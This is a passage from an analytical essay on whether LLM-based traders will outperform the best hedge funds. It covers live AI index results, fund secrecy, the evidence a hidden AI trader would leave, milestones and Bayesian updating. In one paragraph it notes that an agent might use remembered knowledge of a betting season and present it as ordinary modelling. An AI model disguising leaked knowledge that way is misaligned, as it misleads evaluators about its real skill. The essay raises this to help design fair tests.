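These funds' records come mostly from specialised models. A Chinese index launched in November 2024 provides a rare public record of an LLM, Baidu's Ernie, choosing shares without human intervention. The index returned 23.2% in its first year, compared with 11.6% and 14.7% for two indexes of dividend-paying companies, according to Caixin's *AI-Powered Stock Index Bests Benchmarks in Debut Year* (2025).

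The index ran live, so leakage is not a concern. Its turnover was 562% a year, which would cost a fund about 1 point at the charges used in the KTD-Fin backtest, not enough to erase its 8.5-point lead over the closer benchmark. However, that lead would be statistically significant only if the yearly volatility of the gap between the two was below about 4.3%, and an index of 50 shares chosen monthly could easily exceed that. AI hedge funds have a longer record, and their lead over other hedge funds disappeared after 2017.

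Inside trading firms, LLMs mostly assist researchers. Chris Taylor, a partner at a quantitative trading firm in London, finds them most useful for exploring and implementing ideas that experienced people supply. He told Hedgeweek, in *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, that they are poor at finding new trading ideas because their training data contain a lot of bad investment research and little, if any, that is good. They also make overfitting easier by finding patterns that improve a backtest but add much less in live trading. Taylor sees this even when his firm corrects for the number of ideas it has tried.

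A lack of good examples may not hold models back permanently, because they have already solved mathematics problems that no mathematician had solved. But trading ideas take far longer to check than proofs.

Cheap coding help has made it easier to build a simple trading model, but Amadeo Alentorn, who runs systematic share trading at Jupiter Asset Management, says that competing at the top is still "an arms race". Jupiter has collected live data for 20 years, so its backtests can use exactly what the firm knew on each day, which prevents one kind of leakage. It also has private records of what its own trades cost. A newcomer with a better language model could not buy either dataset. Capital matters too, and the quant firm Xantium plans to start independently in 2027 with $9 billion.

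Alentorn and Taylor both work for established firms and may overestimate what protects those firms, but the Chinese results give their argument some independent support. In the first half of 2026, products from firms managing over 5 billion yuan beat their indexes by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 0.1 points for products from firms managing less than 1 billion. Better data and computers could explain the gap, but so could skill, because skilled firms grow large.

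High-Flyer had far better access to AI expertise than most funds, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the AI laboratory DeepSeek. It is therefore the closest public case to Mollick's scenario of a laboratory that trades with its own models. This expertise did not prevent High-Flyer's July losses after a sudden change in the market. The losses are weak evidence of how well DeepSeek's language models trade, because High-Flyer's share-picking models may be entirely separate.

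### What secrecy does to the evidence

A firm with a working AI trader has good reason to stay out of public contests, so the public failures are a biased sample.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance some firm already has an AI that trades better than the best people. Public contests might show no sign of such an AI 95% of the time if it exists and 99% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96, so a run of contests in which AI fails lowers the estimate only from 10% to 9.6%. These failures are much stronger evidence about public chatbots with simple instructions, because anyone can enter those in a contest.

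AI-managed exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like a company's, have a similar bias. Most such funds in the United States publish their holdings every day, so a firm with a valuable secret strategy would be unlikely to use one.

A well-known fund can still keep its returns secret. Medallion's yearly results became widely available only with Zuckerman's book, three decades after the fund started. Bawa (2026), in *Renaissance and Citadel Tell the SEC Their Employee Funds Are Zero Percent*, notes that Renaissance's July filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists 0% of Medallion's assets as independently valued, compared with 99% for its outside funds. Outsiders therefore have to take the best record in trading partly on trust. This doesn't suggest fraud, and Zuckerman says that the SEC spent two years in Renaissance's offices and that he has seen no evidence of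 wrongdoing.

But using secrecy to explain every missing result would make the forecast impossible to test. A small AI trader that earned $50 million a year could stay hidden indefinitely, but one that took most of the available profit would leave traces.

### Traces that a secret trader would leave

Profits are the most direct sign of whether AI dominates trading. If AI were taking most of the profit, human funds' alpha should shrink. But alpha's share of hedge fund returns recently reached its highest level in more than 30 years, according to Goldman Sachs' *Hedge Funds Have Momentum After Posting Double-Digit Returns Last Year*. This is evidence against a hidden takeover on that scale, though the figure includes quant funds as well as human-run ones. Goldman Sachs (2026) also attributes nearly 85% of human stock pickers' gross alpha in the first half of 2026 to the AI boom, and much of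 that alpha may disappear if AI shares are treated as a factor. Profits also can't show whether an AI or the people working with it found the trades.

Market share measures how widely firms use machines, not how skilled those machines are. Quants do about 35% to 42% of share trading in China and 60% to 70% in the United States, by 虎嗅网's estimates. They manage a smaller share of the money. Chinese hedge funds held 9.1 trillion yuan in September 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Chinese hedge fund assets hit record $1.37tn as global investors seek diversification* (2026), so the 2.6 trillion run by quants was a little under 30%. Clients also follow past returns, so market share can grow after a lucky year.

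**Fund closures** can mean that a fund has stopped accepting new money or that it has shut down. A fund that stops accepting money, as Medallion did, may have a profitable strategy that can't absorb more, though a firm might also close a fund to make it seem exclusive. Hedgeweek reported that only one of Qube's four funds was open to new capital. When human-run funds shrink or shut down, machines may have beaten them, but there are other explanations. Several well-known Chinese stock pickers lost at least half their assets by mid-2026, in a market where results depended heavily on owning AI shares.

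**Hiring** could show that a firm's AI does its research, if profits rose for years while the firm employed fewer researchers and more engineers. Job cuts alone are weak evidence, because firms also cut staff after poor results, as Walleye Capital, Engineers Gate and Samlyn Capital did in the autumn of 2026.

**Disclosed holdings** show only part of what a firm does. US firms disclose their shareholdings only once a quarter, so trades that last a few hours or days usually don't appear in the filings. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies cuts Nvidia stake ahead of $500m share price rout* reports that Renaissance cut its Nvidia holding by more than 99% in the third quarter of 2026, before the shares fell sharply. The timing may have been luck, since a firm with thousands of positions will make some good sales by chance.

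**The speed of price adjustment** is the hardest trace to hide, because a trader who acts on news moves the price. Researchers can measure how long a share takes to reach its new price after an announcement. If the delay shrinks most for long or complicated documents, traders are probably using AI to read them. Profits from trading on ChatGPT's reading of headlines have faded, which fits this pattern. But researchers can't tell from faster price adjustment which firm is responsible or whether anyone is making unusual profits. Many competing firms with the same model would speed up prices as much as one firm far ahead of its rivals.

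## Milestones and evidence that would confirm or refute the forecast

Someone who forecasts that AI will soon trade better than the best hedge funds can explain away almost any result. They can say that an AI fund lost money because the real winners may be keeping their results secret, or that AI funds earn nothing because competition between them may have removed the profit. A forecaster can limit such excuses by writing down in advance which results would count as evidence for or against the forecast, and how much.

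### From a loose forecast to a question with an answer

The wording of a question can change an estimate more than evidence does. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten complained that their estimates for a question about AI-created songs ran from 5% to 80%, depending on what counted as an AI-created song. The essay *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* reports that one forecaster knew at least five definitions of "human-level" general AI.

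The forecast "AI will soon trade better than the best hedge funds" has the same problem. The table replaces each of its vague parts with something a judge can check.

| Part | What the loose forecast leaves open | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| System | How much people may help | An LLM agent chooses every trade. People may set risk limits and replace the model, but they log each change and never approve or block a trade |
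| Market | Any market at all | Shares in S&P 500 companies, bought or sold short |
| Capital | $10,000 or $10 billion | At least $1 billion of real money throughout |
| Costs | Returns before or after costs | Returns after all fees and after trading, borrowing and computing costs, for agent and humans alike |
| Human comparison | Which funds are "the best" | The ten hedge funds with the best risk-adjusted record on 31 December 2027, among those that trade US shares, manage at least $1 billion and leave final decisions to people |
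| Risk adjustment | None | Alpha divided by its own volatility, after removing exposure to the market, common styles and the AI boom |
| Length | One good month or ten years | 1 January 2028 to 31 December 2032 |
| Judge | Nobody in particular | An auditor who gets the trades directly from the brokers and may not bet on the question |
| Deadline | "Soon" | The auditor publishes the answer by 30 June 2033. If no agent enters, or the agent stops early, the answer is no |

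The answer is yes if the agent's ratio of alpha to volatility exceeds the ten funds' average by a statistically significant margin. If several agents enter, the auditor corrects the significance test for the number of agents.

Dividing alpha by volatility prevents an agent from winning by borrowing, because borrowing that doubles its alpha also doubles its volatility. The comparison uses the ten funds' average because the best fund's lead would be partly luck. Over five years, the luckiest of ten equally skilled funds would typically show a ratio about 0.7 too high.

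A rule picks the funds because a list drawn up in 2026 could miss a fund that rises later. *Hurdles* also defines "leading lab" by a rule, counting any AI lab that in the last two years trained a model with at least about 1% of the computing power of the largest training run. Some of the ten funds will have been lucky before 2028, which makes the test slightly easier for the agent.

The question is still strict, so a "yes" would be strong evidence of dominance. If one agent enters and all eleven alphas are independent, the agent needs an observed ratio about 0.9 above the human average. It needs a true lead of 1.3 to have an 80% chance of passing. An agent with a true lead of 0.5 would be much better than the humans but would pass only about 19% of the time, so a "no" would not rule out a smaller lead.

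### Existing questions about AI and profit

Public forecasting sites already have questions of this kind. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a foundation-model-based AI system make $50M in realized profits* concerns profits from no more than $1 million of traditional investments and trades. A foundation model is a large general model, such as an LLM, and "realized" profits exclude gains that exist only on paper.

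But the target is a poor measure of skill. A system that started with $1 million in December 2026 would have to grow it 51-fold in about three years, a return of roughly 270% a year. At Medallion's 66% a year before fees, it would have only about $4.6 million by the end. A gambler with no skill who makes fair all-or-nothing bets has a 1 in 51 chance of reaching the target. If 35 people tried this independently, at least one would probably succeed. An AI fund with steady returns and billions of dollars could dominate its market without ever qualifying.

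Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024) gives the AI $100,000 and a few months on a "retail web platform". At one point, 57 forecasters put the chance of success before 2030 at 16.3%. Success would not necessarily show skill at trading, because an AI could succeed by selling goods online, which requires no edge over market prices.

*Will my stock trading model exceed 100% CAGR?* took bets on whether a trader's model would double its money in a year, which is a compound annual growth rate (CAGR) of 100%. The trader both invited the bets and reported the results. The model was offline from February to early May because of a faulty motherboard, and bettors had to guess how the outage would affect the judgement. Doubling takes a gain of 5.9% a month over 12 months, but 8.0% a month if only nine months count. After the repair, the trader reported a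 gain of 14.2% for most of May, when the S&P 500 gained 2.9%. This is weak evidence of skill because there was no outside judge or risk adjustment.

One of these weaknesses is easy to reduce. The author of *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* promised not to bet on it.

### A ladder of milestones

A single question that resolves in 2033 is of little use before then. *Hurdles* recommends using several overlapping questions when a concept is too vague for one, and credits the approach to the think tank CSET. The milestones below apply it to LLM-based trading. Their thresholds are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones, as long as they do so before seeing the results.

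| Milestone | Status in December 2026 | Counts for the forecast | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity with top forecasters | Bots trail Metaculus's Pros by 0.3 points, well within luck | In two more tournaments, the 95% interval rules out a deficit above 5 points | The Pros win clearly in two more tournaments |
| Beating the market price | None of 527 ForecastBench entries does so after correction for multiple tests | A system named in advance beats the price on new questions | The intervals of three leading systems rule out a Brier score lead above 0.01 |
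| Profit in a simulated betting season | The best model lost 7.9% on average | An average profit across 20 runs in each of three seasons that the model can't remember | The leading models of 2028 still lose on average, or stop betting |
| Alpha in a masked backtest | No significant positive alpha | Significant alpha in two markets, after correction for the number of models | For the largest models, the interval for average alpha stays below 2% a year |
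| Registered live record | None long enough | Significant alpha over three years, after correction for all registered systems | Ten or more systems finish, none passes, and their combined alpha is negative |
| Fund record after fees | Medallion has one, but no LLM-run fund does | An LLM-run fund with over $1 billion has significant alpha over five years | Five or more such funds trail human-run funds as a group over five years |
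| Displacement of human-run capital | Quants run a little under 30% of Chinese hedge fund money | AI-run funds hold most hedge fund money, and human-run funds' alpha in dollars has halved | Human-run funds keep their assets and alpha for five years after an LLM-run fund succeeds |

The parity threshold uses a margin because "no significant difference" is too easy to achieve in a short tournament. A deficit of 5 points means the bots typically give the actual outcome a probability about 5% lower than the Pros do. The spring 2026 result just met this standard.

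The result also depends on which bots are counted. Wilson reports that the ten best bots nearly tied with the Pros in summer, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. The human standard can also be vague. Metaculus (2024) asks when an AI will be "amongst the best forecasters" on the site, and the median of 14 early answers was July 2027. A bot led the Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026, and someone could argue that this already met the standard.

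Testing whether a system beats the market price takes much less time if the system is named in advance. Cassi's lead over the price is about 2.5 standard errors by Dominus's figures. A Bonferroni correction for 527 entries raises the threshold to 3.9, which Cassi would reach only with about two and a half times as many resolved questions and the same lead. A fresh test of Cassi alone would require only 1.96.

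Only a profit over a KellyBench betting season would suggest that a model can beat the odds. A smaller loss may not be progress towards that, because a model can cut its loss almost to zero by giving up and placing penny bets. One GPT-5.4 run sensibly did this after finding that it had no edge.

The seasons must also be new to the model. Grady and colleagues warn that an agent could benefit from remembering what a season was like, even if it recalls no scores. The 2023–24 season had 3.28 goals per match, against a historical average of 2.67, and fewer draws than usual. An agent that remembered this could lower its estimates for draws and present the change as ordinary modelling. Grady and colleagues plan a live version of the test once models start to do well.

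Masked backtests need many more years than most developers use. Wang found that alpha estimated from a single run of about a year has a standard error of 7.2 points. Detecting an alpha of 5 points a year with 80% power would take

(2.8 × 7.2 / 5)² ≈ 16 years

of market data. Repeated runs of one year can't replace those years, but a tester still needs them, because two runs that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. Wang's average alpha, with an interval that ends at 0.1%, would already meet the threshold against the forecast, but none of the six models was among the largest.

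A live record is registered if the operator gives an outside party the system's rules, start date and full list of accounts before the first trade. Otherwise an operator could run 20 accounts and reveal only the best. An operator can register a record without exposing a secret method by publishing a digital fingerprint of each day's trades and releasing the trades themselves years later. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the trades but makes later changes to them detectable. Wang's benchmark already uses such fingerprints for its data and records.

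AI systems may reach these milestones out of order. The Medallion fund achieved its record with specialised models that nobody entered in a forecasting tournament, and a general model could become a good market maker while still mediocre at predicting elections. Failure at an early milestone is therefore weaker evidence against the forecast than failure by many well-funded AI funds.

### How much a result should change the estimate

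Let p be the probability of the forecast before a result, a the probability of the result if the forecast is true, and b its probability if the forecast is false. The probability after the result is

new p = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

All the inputs below are illustrative. Suppose the prior for the rewritten question is 10%, close to the 8% that the record of bold AI predictions suggests. An LLM agent then passes the masked-backtest milestone. The forecaster thinks that this had an 80% chance of happening if the forecast is true and a 30% chance if it is false:

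0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.23

The estimate rises to about 23%. The 30% is far above the 5% error rate of a significance test because AI could have real alpha in a backtest and still never beat the best funds, and because an unnoticed leak could produce a pass.

If no agent passes by the deadline, the estimate falls to about 3%. Before the result, the probability of a pass is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35%. The average of the two possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, equals the current estimate of 10%. A forecaster who expects the coming evidence to raise the estimate on average should raise it now.

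The same formula shows how little a short contest matters:

| Result | Chance if the forecast is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Estimate moves from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI beats people in a two-week contest | 42% | 40% | 1.05 | 10.4% |
| An agent passes the masked backtest | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 23% |
| An agent passes the registered three-year test | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |
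| Four model generations bring no gain in alpha | 15% | 60% | 0.25 | 2.7% |

The result of the trading contest is weak evidence about the forecast. Its likelihood ratio is near 1 because the result depends mostly on luck, and because a forecast about 2033 can be true even if today's agents trade badly. If only AI models enter, an AI is certain to win, so an AI win has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and is no evidence either way.

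Two results from the same system should not be treated as independent evidence. If the agent that passed the masked backtest then passes a second one on similar shares, whatever caused the first pass, including a leak, probably caused the second too. If a second pass has a 90% chance when the forecast is true and an 80% chance when it is false, the likelihood ratio is only 1.125 and the estimate rises to 25%. Multiplying the odds by 2.7 again would raise it to 44%.

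### What would refute the forecast

A missed deadline refutes a dated forecast. If the auditor finds in 2033 that the milestone was not met and the forecaster changes the date to 2038, the 2038 date is a new forecast, and the old one counts as a miss.

A few uneventful years before the deadline are much weaker evidence. If AI had a 10% chance of reaching a milestone each year, it would still have a 59% chance of not reaching it within five years. *Hurdles* points out that people who always predict no change look accurate until the change comes. Someone who gives zero probability to an event with a 2% yearly chance will, on average, look slightly more accurate than a well-calibrated forecaster for decades.

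The trajectory behind the forecast is easier to test than the date. It assumes that models become better traders as their general capabilities improve. Several model generations with large general gains and no change in alpha would be strong evidence against it.

This test would have old and new models trade the same masked days, with the same tools and several runs each, and should compare the first generation with the last. If each generation adds 2 points of alpha a year and the difference between two models' returns has a volatility of 6%, detecting one generation's gain with 80% power would take (2.8 × 6 / 2)² ≈ 71 years of data. Detecting the 8-point gain over four generations would take about 4.4 years.

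Another advantage of this test is that competition can't explain a failure. Prices from 2022 don't change when a 2028 model trades on them in a simulation, so crowding among later AI traders can't have removed the profit. Giving the models only prices would be unfair, though, because stronger models may gain most from reading long documents. The test should also include disguised company filings and news.

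Results so far lean towards refuting the forecast, because stronger models mostly did not trade better in live contests. But those contests were too short to detect gains of a few points.

AI forecasting could also plateau at the human level. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) quotes a prediction by the AI researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that chance causes most of the remaining error and that people are already near the limit. The post's author usually disagrees with them but has found no decisive refutation and considers the prediction a good test. If the trend continues, bots should be well past the best people by mid-2027. The author expects a decisive answer by mid-2028.

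If the best bots were still only as accurate as the Pros in 2028, the case for superhuman traders would be weaker, but it would still stand, because an AI can make money without being more accurate than a good human forecaster. According to the post, an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours to find and analyse one. Such an AI would have to profit from acting quickly and betting on many markets, and would gain little on large, slow bets.

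### Hidden success and vanished profit

Defenders of the forecast could explain away almost any disappointing result by saying that somebody has already succeeded in secret, or that AI traders are excellent but compete away one another's profits. Both could be true, and each implies different evidence from the simpler explanation that AI traders have no edge.

| Observation | One firm is secretly far ahead | Many good AI traders compete | AI traders have no edge |
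|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha of known AI funds | Zero or negative | About zero | Zero or negative |
| Alpha of human-run funds | Falls if the firm is large | Falls | No change |
| Price errors after news | Shrink slowly, if the firm limits its trading | Shrink quickly | No change |
| New public models in masked backtests | Could do well or badly | Positive alpha | No alpha |
| Old and new models trading side by side | Could differ or not | New ones do better | No consistent difference |

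The alpha of human-run funds is more useful for distinguishing the three explanations than the alpha of known AI funds, which people usually argue about but which barely helps. If AI had competed away the available profit, human-run funds could not still be earning it. Alpha recently reached a high as a share of hedge fund returns, which is evidence against both a large secret winner and complete competition, though the AI boom inflates the figure.

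Claims of hidden success are already circulating. The July post describes two, both of which its author believed. One founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events. Another said their AI was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to cancel out market movements.

Luck is hard to rule out even for the Kalshi claim. If prices are fair, no betting strategy can give a person more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. Success would therefore be convincing if the person had been chosen in advance. But if 200,000 people had tried equally bold strategies, three or four could have succeeded by luck, and they would be the most likely to mention it at a conference. The full list of bets would help, because thousands of small wins are much harder to explain by luck than a few enormous ones. An auditor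 could check the list without learning how the AI chose the bets.

If an AI could dominate trading in secret, the lack of public reports of one may be weaker evidence against the forecast. A continued lack of reports still can't support the forecast, because it is at least as likely if no such AI exists, so its likelihood ratio is at most 1. A forecaster who relies on secrecy should therefore state how much profit could stay hidden, and for how long.

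The Kalshi founder said he did not expect to repeat his gain, because his AI had taken the easy profits and rivals with similar systems had begun competing for the rest. If he is right, the same strategy should earn less each month, and Kalshi's prices should have become more accurate on comparable questions. Kalshi's price history alone could confirm or contradict the second prediction.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about how complete this competition would be. One expected AI forecasters to remove any mispricing instantly, since everyone would use similar systems. Another replied that new information arrives every second, so mispricings would keep appearing and AI would exploit them before a person could react. If the second reader is right, the fastest AI firms will keep profiting while human traders' short-term profits disappear. If AI funds still have no alpha by 2033 and human-run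 funds still do, competition between AI traders can't explain the AI funds' lack of alpha.
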